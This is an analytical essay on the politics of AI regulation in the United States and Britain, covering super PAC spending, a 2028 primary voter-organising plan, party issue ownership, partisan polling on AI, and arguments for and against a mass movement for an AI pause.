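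White made a similar point before the New York vote, in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). White said that one junior member of Congress would make little difference to federal AI law, but that the super PACs were sending a message to other candidates. Kovacevich thinks both networks were sending one. Leading the Future wanted politicians to fear regulating AI without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to know that somebody would defend them if they did.

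In a report on Encode AI's website, Calvin argues that the money spent for Bores ruined the industry's attempt at intimidation. Other politicians have seen that a target can become nationally known and nearly win. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his state Senate contest on the same day as the New York primary, after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He had campaigned against the industry's super PACs and promised to keep working on AI.

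But Bores and Fiefia were willing to fight, and people who were frightened off are much harder to find. Bores wrote before the primary that Democratic leaders were already telling candidates in competitive races to avoid the subject of AI, and Gizmodo quotes his warning of a "chilling effect" if he lost. The next sponsor of an AI bill cannot count on a $19 million defence, because it would depend on a few rich donors being willing to pay again. Kovacevich doubts there will be another battle like the one over Bores.

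Voters could be a stronger defence if candidates knew they existed. A thousand people who are known to vote in a primary, and who ask about AI at a candidate's meetings, give that candidate votes to win or lose. But organisers would have to find those people before the election and keep them interested until then.

### Pressing presidential candidates in 2028

Humans in Control plans to do this in the next presidential primaries. Vael Gates founded the organisation in January 2026 to build a bipartisan movement for AI safeguards. In August, Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director. The organisation aims to make the winner of the 2028 election more likely to take meaningful executive action on AI in early 2029. Its long-term goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

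Humans in Control is recruiting in states likely to vote early in the presidential primaries. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. As the campaigns develop, volunteers will go to candidates' events and ask what they would do about AI. Candidates often have not settled their positions at that stage. A president can direct federal agencies and open international negotiations without waiting for Congress to pass a law. One arm of the organisation is a charity that educates the public and trains volunteers, and the other can do the work with candidates that a charity may not legally fund.

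Early contests can be very close. Rick Santorum beat Mitt Romney by 34 votes in Iowa's Republican caucuses in 2012, when about 121,500 people voted. If 1% of them had decided on a single issue and split 80 to 20 between the two candidates, they would have favored one by 729 votes. Most early contests are not nearly so close, but candidates cannot know in advance which ones will be. Some of them will also have spent a year meeting voters at small gatherings.

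The plan could fail even if every candidate talks about AI. Humans in Control raises jobs, scams, data centres and children's safety alongside the loss of human control, so a candidate could please much of its audience with a promise about chatbots, without addressing catastrophic risk. Candidates might also all adopt the same vague position. If they all adopted a strong one, the plan would have succeeded, even though voters would then have no reason to choose between them over AI. In Manhattan, the leading candidates mostly agreed about regulation, so the subject probably decided fewer votes.

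Volunteer numbers will be the earliest evidence. Humans in Control had formed teams and held presentations in several states by the autumn of 2026, but considered it too early to say whether volunteers would stay, take on real responsibility and keep their teams going without close staff support. If most people who join in 2026 have left by the end of 2027, few will remain to send to the candidates' events.

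The organisation could measure its effect on voters by choosing at random which of several similar towns get its presentations first. Some months later, a pollster could ask likely primary voters in all the towns which issues would make them reject a candidate they otherwise liked. If AI came up no more often in the towns that had the presentations, the volunteers would have found people who already cared but created few new issue voters.

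Candidates' behaviour is harder to test, because a promise made in one state is soon known in the others. A specific commitment, such as requiring independent tests before a company may train a more powerful system, would be better evidence than expressing general concern. The evidence would be stronger still if the candidate repeated the commitment to donors from the AI industry and kept it after winning the nomination, when volunteers in the early states had no more votes to offer.

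## Whether a major party will take up AI risk

A president who promised strict AI rules would still need a party in Congress to pass them and defend them afterwards. In late 2026 the Democrats were moving towards regulating AI, while President Trump resisted. But most Democrats talked about electricity bills, children and jobs, and those who spoke openly about catastrophe came mainly from the left of the party.

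### When parties adopt an issue

In a 1996 article, the political scientist John Petrocik argued that candidates try to make an election about the problems voters already trust their party to solve. He used the term "issue ownership" for a party's lasting reputation for handling an issue better than its rival. Republicans, for example, have this reputation on crime. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of Americans agreed with Republicans on crime and 29% with Democrats. A party can also lead on an issue temporarily when its rival governs badly, which Petrocik compared to a lease.

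*Issue Evolution* (1989), by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, explains how a new issue comes to divide the parties, using race as its main example. In a 1962 survey, about 23% of Americans thought Democrats were more likely to make sure Black people got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 21% named Republicans, and most saw no difference. In 1964 a Democratic president signed the Civil Rights Act, and the Republican nominee, Barry Goldwater, voted against it. By the end of that year, 60% named Democrats and 7% named Republicans. Voters noticed the difference after leading politicians had taken opposite sides. Carmines and Stimson thought that very few issues ever come to divide the parties this way.

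Party leaders also prefer issues that unite their own supporters and divide the other side's. Politicians who are losing have the most reason to look for such issues.

A party is most likely to take up AI risk if voters don't already trust its rival more on the subject, if its own side is united on it and the other side is divided, and if its leaders will take a position that voters can tell apart from the other party's. These conditions can hold for AI in general without holding for catastrophic risk.

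### Whom voters trust on AI

In mid-September 2026, Republicans seemed to have a small edge on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. The gap was within the margin of error, but it attracted attention because AI was the only subject in the poll on which Republicans led. On AI, they were 15 points ahead among people aged 45 to 64 and 32 points behind among those under 30.

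Later polls favoured the Democrats. A week after the Times/Siena result, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave them a significant advantage. The table adds three more polls: Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), and the undated *Party Handling of Issues*.

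| Poll | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Chose neither party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, in Rothschild | Published 15 September | 40% | 42% | About 18% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 29 September | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator Research | 1–5 October | 32% | 23% | 44% |
| *Party Handling of Issues* | Undated | 18% | 20% | 63% |

The polls differ partly because some made it easier than others to avoid choosing a party. Even so, unusually many people chose neither party on AI. In Navigator's poll, 44% did, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration.

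Quinnipiac's 13-point Democratic lead on AI also does not establish that the party owns the issue. The same voters preferred a Democratic House by 12 points, so the party's general popularity could account for nearly all of that lead. On health care, which Democrats do own, they led by 24. Their lead on AI seems to depend on the party's current popularity and could disappear when voters tire of the party.

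### The Democrats

Bores's claim that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid the subject of AI appeared in an opinion piece. He had an interest in presenting his own race as decisive, and Gizmodo reports no confirmation from anyone else.

If leaders did give that advice, the party's possible presidential candidates ignored it. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes an analysis of posts and press releases by 21 of them. Between January and mid-October, their mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled, and technology became the second most common subject of their press releases, after jobs and the economy. Most of these mentions concerned data centres and banning phones in schools. The analysis covered technology in general, not only AI, and was commissioned by a nonprofit that campaigns for tech regulation.

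The election gave Democrats more encouragement to take up AI. More than half of voters told NBC News that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, and those voters backed Democrats by 64% to 34% (Mesa, 2026, *Democrats' AI Dilemma*). When an October Times/Siena poll let voters name any issue, fewer than 0.5% put AI or data centres first (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). But strategists looking for an issue that helps Democrats will still take the NBC result into account.

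Bernie Sanders, the independent senator who sits with the Democrats, has clearly taken up the risk of an AI catastrophe. On 23 September he and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their definition includes any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Sanders combines the proposal with his usual attack on the power of the very rich, so his supporters can back the bill without thinking much about extinction.

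Party leaders have been more cautious. Hakeem Jeffries, whom House Democrats have nominated for speaker, said in September that Congress needed to start acting urgently, and he later dismissed Trump's voluntary safety agreement with AI companies as "entirely unenforceable". Two days after the midterms, Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, listed protecting consumers from data centres' energy costs among his priorities, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of the party's main voices on AI, plans a bill that would have independent experts test leading models against safety standards. Such testing could reduce catastrophic risk, depending on what the standards cover.

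Democrats agree that AI should be regulated but not on how. One party insider told Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026): "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* describes progressives who want moratoriums and worker protections, business-friendly members who prefer milder versions, others who would start with disclosure rules and children's safety, and a group that favours independent audits of the most powerful models.

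### The Republicans

Voters can easily recognise Trump's position. At a summit with technology executives he argued that AI companies should "self-regulate", and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. His administration does acknowledge some of the danger. Its Super Intelligence Force first met in October and commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*), but a report does not oblige companies to do anything.

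Populist critics in the Republican Party object to different things. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee senator, led the 2025 amendment that stopped Congress from blocking state AI laws, mainly to protect children and musicians. Josh Hawley has gone further, introducing a bill that year with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test advanced systems for dangers including loss of control. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has signed the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) reports that Bannon, Sanders and Casar all appeared at the institute's conference in Washington in September 2026.

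These critics have an audience among Republican voters. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll, found that 77% of Republican likely voters approved of Trump's overall performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. That gap makes AI a promising issue for Democrats who want to divide Republicans.

AI risk has not yet divided Republican politicians very much, since most of their leaders have stayed with Trump. The midterms may have made a revolt less likely. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) names five Republicans backed by the safety side's super PACs, four of whom lost. AI was probably not the reason they lost, but they will not be in Congress to press for safety laws.

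### The likely candidates in 2028

Vice President JD Vance has the most developed position among the Republicans. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that he suspected a "Trojan horse" when AI executives called for government oversight in September. Vance worries that heavy regulation would protect the largest companies from smaller rivals and help China. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he said he had read a scenario in which AI escapes human control, but he doubted that China would stop if the United States did.

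Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has been among the loudest Republican supporters of state AI regulation. If he runs against Vance, Republican primary voters may have a real choice on AI policy, though the two may not differ on catastrophic risk.

Among the Democrats, California governor Gavin Newsom has the longest record. He vetoed one AI safety bill and then signed a milder one, so he can present himself to donors as moderate and to campaigners as experienced. In a 2023 speech in London, then Vice President Kamala Harris acknowledged that AI could endanger humanity's existence, then asked whether a faulty algorithm that deprived an old man of his health care was not "existential for him". The line is effective for a candidate, and it shifts the audience's attention from the distant danger to the near one.

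### A small party in Britain

In a parliamentary system, a small party can take up an issue before the large ones do. Britain's voting rules make it hard for small parties to win seats, but a small party can still take enough votes from a large one to make it lose close seats. David Cameron promised a referendum on leaving the European Union in January 2013, when UKIP, the party that most wanted to leave, had no members in the House of Commons.

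The conditions for something similar on AI exist. *UK Compass* found that voters deserting Labour, who tend to worry more about AI, tended to choose the Greens if they still trusted the state to act and Reform UK, the right-wing populist party, if they did not. Both groups liked the idea of regulation as a way to limit billionaires' power over technology. Either party could use that argument against Labour without upsetting its new supporters.

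But the same survey suggests that a rival would do better to attack Labour over medical records than over superintelligence. The voters Labour has kept tend to favour letting technology companies use health service data, while those it has lost tend to oppose it strongly, so a rival could use the issue to split Labour's coalition.

The nearest American equivalent to a small party is a faction. Progressives cannot win the presidency alone, but they can threaten moderate Democrats in primaries, and that threat may be enough to change the party's position.

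### Why neither party may adopt it

Money gives both parties a reason to hold back. Haven (2026) argues in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* that Republicans and Democrats both have a long record of giving way to the technology industry, which is now courting the Democrats. Mesa describes a program built by a Jeffries staffer, which generated a memo in September recommending hearings "rather than a bill". The memo also suggested that Jeffries not echo Coxon's warning, because Anthropic had donated to Democrats. His office says that he did not know about the program and never used its material, so the memo is poor evidence of his views. AI donors also do not all want the same thing, since Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of regulation.

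Rivalry with China is a better argument against a pause than against testing. A Democrat who wants to stop development has to explain why China would stop too, but one who wants independent tests can say that nobody gains from a model its makers can't control. Democrats can also criticize the administration's own record on China. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) cites reporting that the administration worked to send advanced chips to buyers who supplied China's military.

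A more serious obstacle is that immediate concerns offer a party an easier win. Protecting households from data centres' energy costs would unite Democrats, embarrass Republicans and have an effect voters could see on their monthly bills. A ban on superintelligence would instead divide Democrats over a technology no voter has seen.

### Why one may

The Democrats still have a good opportunity to take up AI risk. Many voters trust neither party on AI, and Trump has taken a clear position that Democrats can oppose. New members can also change a party's position. Carmines and Stimson traced the Democrats' shift on race partly to the liberal senators who arrived after the 1958 midterms. In 2026 the Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and one of the new senators, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to regulate AI.

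A disaster could speed this up. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. House Democrats cast 262 votes when they nominated Jeffries, so if every member voted, they would need roughly 30 Republicans to reach the required 290. Mills also thought Democrats could attach AI rules to bills Congress must pass every year.

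Campaigners disagree about whether one party should adopt the issue. Gage reports that Public First's network thinks both parties have to adopt it, while the groups she calls AI populists want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry. The populists' approach fits parties' incentives better, because a party gains little from an issue it shares with its rival. But the populists care mostly about who controls AI, and a party that took its programme from them might do little to make the technology safer.

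Democrats will most likely campaign on regulating AI in 2028, with catastrophic risk covered by testing rules that few candidates mention. Trahan's bill will be an early sign of whether the party is taking up part of the issue, which it will have done if the bill's standards cover weapons and loss of control and Schumer and Jeffries give it floor time. Among Republicans, the sign would be a presidential contender who breaks with Trump over dangerous models as well as data centres. If the Democrats' polling lead on AI outlasted a fall in the party's general popularity, that would suggest their temporary advantage on the issue had become a lasting one.

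## Whether a mass movement would split the issue along party lines

If the Democrats campaign on regulating AI in 2028, Republican voters may conclude that it is a Democratic cause. This is one of the main worries that supporters of AI safety laws have about building a mass movement. A large campaign makes AI risk worth fighting over, so leading politicians take sides. Their followers use these positions as elite cues, which are signals from a party leader or other trusted figure that show which side of an issue is theirs. Followers adopt their side's view, and a measure that once had support in both parties can pass only when the party that still supports it governs.

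Political scientists have good evidence that voters often follow their leaders, but much less evidence that it takes a mass movement to make leaders disagree. American leaders had begun to disagree on AI while protests were still tiny.

### How voters follow leaders

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that most people assemble their opinions from whatever political messages they happen to hear. People who follow politics closely hear more of these messages and are better at recognising and rejecting those from the other side. So when leaders of both parties agree, the most attentive voters tend to agree too, and when leaders disagree, the most attentive voters are the most divided. American opinion on the Vietnam War fits this account. In 1964, attentive liberals and attentive conservatives were both more likely to support the war than people who paid less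 attention. By 1970, after prominent liberals had turned against the war, attentive liberals had too, while attentive conservatives still tended to support it.

People might instead choose the party that already shares their views, which would produce the same match between party and opinion. Gabriel Lenz tested this in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using surveys that interviewed the same people more than once. In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush wanted to let workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea. Voters who learned the candidates' positions during the campaign tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred, and few changed candidates over the issue. Lenz found much the same for most of the policies he examined, which suggests that issue voters are hard to create.

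Partisans still listen to arguments that contradict their party's leader. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) gave American partisans arguments against their own leader's position on 24 policy issues. Learning the leader's position often moved people more than the arguments did, but the arguments were about as persuasive whether or not people knew their leader disagreed.

The nuclear freeze is a partial exception to the pattern of voters following their party's leaders. President Reagan opposed it, yet about 72% of Americans supported it in 1982 and 1983. He won about 59% of the vote in 1984, so if support for the freeze held up, about half of his voters or more must have favoured it. The parties were less sharply divided then, and one of the two senators who introduced the freeze resolution, Mark Hatfield, was a Republican.

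### How climate change became partisan

In the late 1990s, roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and two-fifths of Republicans said so. By 2018, about four-fifths of Democrats and a third of Republicans did.

Some Republican leaders supported action on climate change during the years when this gap opened. George H. W. Bush had signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992, and John McCain, the party's presidential nominee in 2008, wanted to limit emissions. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) compared decades of news coverage with polls and found a different likely cause. Democratic politicians appeared in climate stories more often than Republican sceptics did, and Republican voters became more doubtful after hearing from the Democrats. This correlation over time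 could have other causes, but it suggests that people also take cues from politicians they dislike. If so, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence could put off Republican voters even if their own leaders ignored it.

Climate opinion did not need mass protest to become partisan. Much of the gap between the parties opened before the largest climate protests. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in 2014, and the school strikes began in 2018. Campaigners were already active as the gap opened, however, and environmental organisations had millions of members.

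The 2022 climate law fits this worry, since it needed a Democratic Congress to pass and lost many of its subsidies under a Republican one. Democrats passed it through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but is limited to matters such as taxes and spending. A law requiring safety tests for AI would probably not qualify, so it would usually need 60 votes to pass, and the same rule would make it harder to repeal.

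### How far opinion on AI has split

Americans can look united or divided on AI, depending on the question. In June, the AI Policy Institute found that large majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. In September, YouGov found that Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a 22-point partisan gap on the pace of development. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a 65-point gap on whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump.

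| Share who… | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose mandatory standards over no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Wanted more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Thought AI was developing too fast | Labow, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Called AI's risks very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Said the government had done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
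| Approved of Trump's AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September | 4% | 40% | 36 |
| Thought Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 73% | 8% | 65 |

The YouGov and AI Policy Institute results are compatible, since someone who considers the risks only somewhat serious can still prefer standards to no rules. If the two polls described the same people, at least 48% of Republicans would want standards without calling the risks very serious, compared with at least 29% of Democrats. Republican support is therefore probably shallower, and a clear signal from a trusted leader might shift it more easily.

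The small gap on standards is also imprecise. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) covers 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, so the margin of error on the difference between the parties, allowing for weighting, is about eight points. The true gap could be from zero to about 13 points. The gap also varies with question wording. An AI Policy Institute poll described in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* found that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans wanted a formal review of the most advanced models before release. On a similar item in the institute's June report, the figures were 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans.

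Partisan gaps are widest on questions that involve judging a politician. The September poll that found so few Democrats approving of Trump's AI policy also found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Even the 65-point gap over Harris and Trump was the smallest among the eight policy areas the Annenberg Public Policy Center tested. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

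Some of the disagreement between the parties is over the policies that campaigners against catastrophic risk most want. In a Fox News (2026) poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public interest. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that in September Americans were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries, and that Trump voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Testing rules therefore start with more Republican support than a pause secured by a treaty, whoever campaigns for either.

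### How the parties changed places

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023, but by 2025 the two parties were about equally worried. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that over those two years, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats. The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the average alone does not show this change.

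Confidence in regulators shifted more. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt this way, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). A similar gap opened over AI companies, which the two parties had distrusted about equally in 2024. By 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in them.

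For *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2024) has surveyed 11 Americans a day since April 2024, with results updated to May 2026. Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Jones hypothesizes that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party is in charge. The Washington Times (2026) describes a poll in which the parties' views of AI companies, roughly equal in 2024, also diverged under the new administration.

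This differs somewhat from following a leader's position on policy. A Democrat who wanted federal oversight in 2024 could want it just as much in 2026 while trusting the people who would run it less. Much of the change in trust could therefore reverse if a Democrat won the presidency.

Opinion on AI catastrophe itself was less partisan, at least in 2025. In a poll described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. In YouGov's comparison over a longer period, however, worry about AI ending humanity grew among liberals but not among conservatives.

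A mass movement cannot have caused most of these changes, because none existed. By mid-2025, PauseAI UK had never drawn 50 people to a protest. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In December 2025 he ordered his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold funds from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the December order clarified the political divisions over AI and pleased industry lobbyists.

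Republican voters have only partly followed Trump. Most still want more regulation, and a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has opposed blocking state AI laws, found that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies. Republican voters may be getting mixed signals. NOTUS obtained a memo in which a Republican strategist warned the party's leaders in Congress that overriding state laws was politically risky. Many voters also seem not to have heard Trump's position, since 42% of Republicans were unsure whether they approved of his AI policy. On Zaller's account, their opinions could still change once they hear it.

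### What experiments have tested

The best way to test whether people follow party leaders on AI safety would be to tell some people which party or politician supports a policy, tell others nothing, and compare their responses. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on political messages about AI, but the messages had no party labels. In late 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy were randomly assigned to read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, or no statement.

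Among participants who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People mostly moved away from their earlier views rather than becoming more committed to them. For instance, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention mainly among pessimists. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, they found no lasting effect on policy preferences.

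The researchers also offered people three petitions. Among those who had read no statement, 45% were willing to sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness by 3 and 3.5 points, but the pessimistic statement, which was the closest to what an AI safety campaign might say, had no significant effect. Only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign. Battiston and colleagues go too far in concluding that politicising AI reduces mobilisation without increasing polarisation, because their politician belonged to no party and talked about jobs and productivity, which gave readers no political side to take.

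*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates and asked, among other things, about a moratorium on powerful AI. This design tests how people react to a party's misconduct, not how they react to learning that the party supports a policy.

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sponsored the same AI testing bill, which makes a better experiment possible. Researchers could truthfully tell some Republicans that Hawley introduced it, others that Blumenthal did, and others nothing about its sponsors. With about 1,300 Republicans in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in support for the bill. They could tell another group that Trump opposes mandatory rules.

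### What a movement could change

Evidence shows that followers tend to move apart when their leaders take opposite sides, and that a change of president can substantially shift trust in AI regulation within two years. No comparable evidence shows that a mass movement would cause a party split on AI, or that avoiding a movement would prevent one. Donors could also push the parties apart, but they are a less convincing cause so far because AI super PACs have helped candidates from both parties.

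A movement could still hasten or deepen a split. Many groups now organising protests over AI come from the climate movement and the left, and if Merkley and Stecula are right, Republicans might react against them. A movement publicly represented by churches, parents and Republican officials would send Republicans a different signal.

Some campaigners would accept a split because a partisan issue at least gets one party's full effort. A policy with broad but mild support can fail to pass for years, as background checks for gun sales have. But the Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress for only six of the 46 years from 1981 to 2026. A partisan bill that could pass only in those years would match a bipartisan bill's overall chances only if it were nearly eight times as likely to pass in each of them as the bipartisan bill is in an average year. Even in those six years, Democrats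 had the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster for only a few months. A partisan bill has better odds in some state legislatures. Democrats govern California and New York, and both have passed safety laws for the largest AI developers, though a federal law could override them.

Cross-party organising may delay a split. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and studied AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, supporters of a law on algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial presented it as a matter of open government and avoided the partisan argument over criminal justice. A computer science professor testified, and the bail industry, which the algorithms threatened, also wanted regulation. But in debates over insurance and hiring, talk of equity tended to divide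 the parties.

Campaigners on catastrophic risk could present testing as a national security measure. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported national-security testing of the most capable models. Local votes against data centres also show that Republicans will restrict AI companies when they are not choosing between parties. But a security argument can also help people who want to develop AI faster to beat China.

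Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so they could not observe any that party conflict had blocked. They also warn of "pseudo-consensus", in which the parties agree on a mild rule for opposite reasons. Republicans may accept a disclosure requirement because it places little burden on companies, while Democrats accept it as a step towards something stricter. The agreement can end when someone proposes the stricter version. Many of the measures that would reduce catastrophic risk, such as the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, are strict, so even a carefully bipartisan campaign might face a party split once it asked for them.

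## The case for and against building a popular movement

A party split is only one of the dangers people see in a popular movement on AI risk. In September 2025, Leicht made the fullest case against building one. Da Rui and Fournes made the fullest case for one about nine months later, while raising money for PauseAI. Most of their disagreements are about checkable facts, but one also depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous.

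| Leicht | Da Rui and Fournes | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|
| Useful demands keep changing, and movements cannot easily change theirs | One simple demand, a pause, can hold a movement together | Fact |
| Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall | No direct answer | Fact |
| More popular causes will take the movement over | A shared charter and a licence that head office can revoke will keep it on course | Fact |
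| Organised support looks fake and devalues genuine support | Politicians respond to supporters they can see and count | Fact |
| The movement's excesses will discredit experts | Peaceful protest and a public break with anyone violent will protect it | Fact |
| Experts and officials can make progress out of public view | Legislators who agree still need a reason to act, and a movement must exist before a crisis comes | Fact, and how much time remains |

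### Whether legislators need a push

Da Rui and Fournes begin with an imaginary member of the European Parliament who more or less believes an expert's briefing on catastrophic risk but does nothing, because no constituent has written to her about it. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares this to managing a fund. Clients forgive a manager who loses money when everyone else does, but not one who loses it alone. A politician who warns about AI before doing so is respectable takes the same kind of risk, and a visible movement would leave her less isolated.

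Their real example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament who asked for more public support. Their summary says she "could not act without public support". Her request is weak evidence for that claim, since politicians nearly always want more supporters, and asking for them can be a polite way to decline. Gause's finding that legislators favoured the preferences of people who protested is better evidence for the general point.

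A member of the French group CeSIA cited as a counterexample the US government's decision in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model. No visible body of voters had asked for this. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without a constituency, but maintained that they will not commit to a lasting international pause without one, because it would hurt a powerful industry for years. He added that another government can reverse an overnight decision just as quickly. The US government itself let Fable return within weeks.

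Others think the obstacle is ignorance. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) argues that most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Alfour devised ControlAI's programme of briefings, and more than 100 British lawmakers have backed the group's campaign. So information alone can win endorsements. But an endorsement carries little political risk, and it doesn't show that those lawmakers would vote to restrain the industry.

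### One demand for a moving target

Leicht's first objection is that the best rules for AI depend on technical facts that keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are and whether progress comes from training a model or from giving it more computing power when it answers. A movement that had organised around stopping at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now be defending an unworkable rule. Its leaders could not easily drop the demand, because members who joined for it would feel betrayed. The measures that experts do agree on, such as protection for whistleblowers, are too modest to draw large crowds to a protest.

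"Pause" avoids some of this because it specifies no model or threshold. Da Rui and Fournes leave the drafting of laws to policy groups. They also say that PauseAI would back a better measure if one emerged. Leicht thinks a movement cannot change course in this way, and PauseAI has not yet had to try.

Leicht compares AI safety with the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different complaints behind one demand. The campaign won the 2016 referendum, but its demand did not specify what should replace EU membership, and politicians fought over that for more than three years. A movement for an AI pause could likewise win but leave other people to decide which systems the pause covers, who checks compliance, and when it ends.

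Leicht's point that progress would be invisible is harder to answer. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because anyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can see the chance of extinction fall, and some apparent victories might raise it. If rules make powerful systems hard to release, companies may keep them in-house, where they could still escape or be stolen. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a summer 2026 interview, Leicht cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control over a model a company was using internally.

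PauseAI demands a pause on development, which would cover even systems that companies don't release. But da Rui and Fournes mostly report progress in emails, volunteers, events and new groups. These figures measure the movement but provide little evidence about the danger.

### Who might take it over

Movement capture happens when goals other than a movement's original ones take it over. Leicht expects it because fear for jobs, environmental concern and dislike of big technology companies are all close to AI safety and much more popular. In March 2026 he applied the argument to a bill from Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would have stopped the construction of data centres. He wrote in *Press Play To Continue* that labour and environmental groups have more supporters and stronger lobbies than AI safety groups, so when the coalition had to compromise, it would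 give up the measures that matter for preventing catastrophe. He expected it to drop controls on chip exports and limits on internal development first.

The bill did include export controls. A reader of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to Leicht's essay, pointed out that it would ban the export of advanced chips to any country without laws to protect workers and the environment and to guard humanity against existential risks. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* called the controls a stopgap, noted that the bill never defined "safe", and described safety concerns as "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI.

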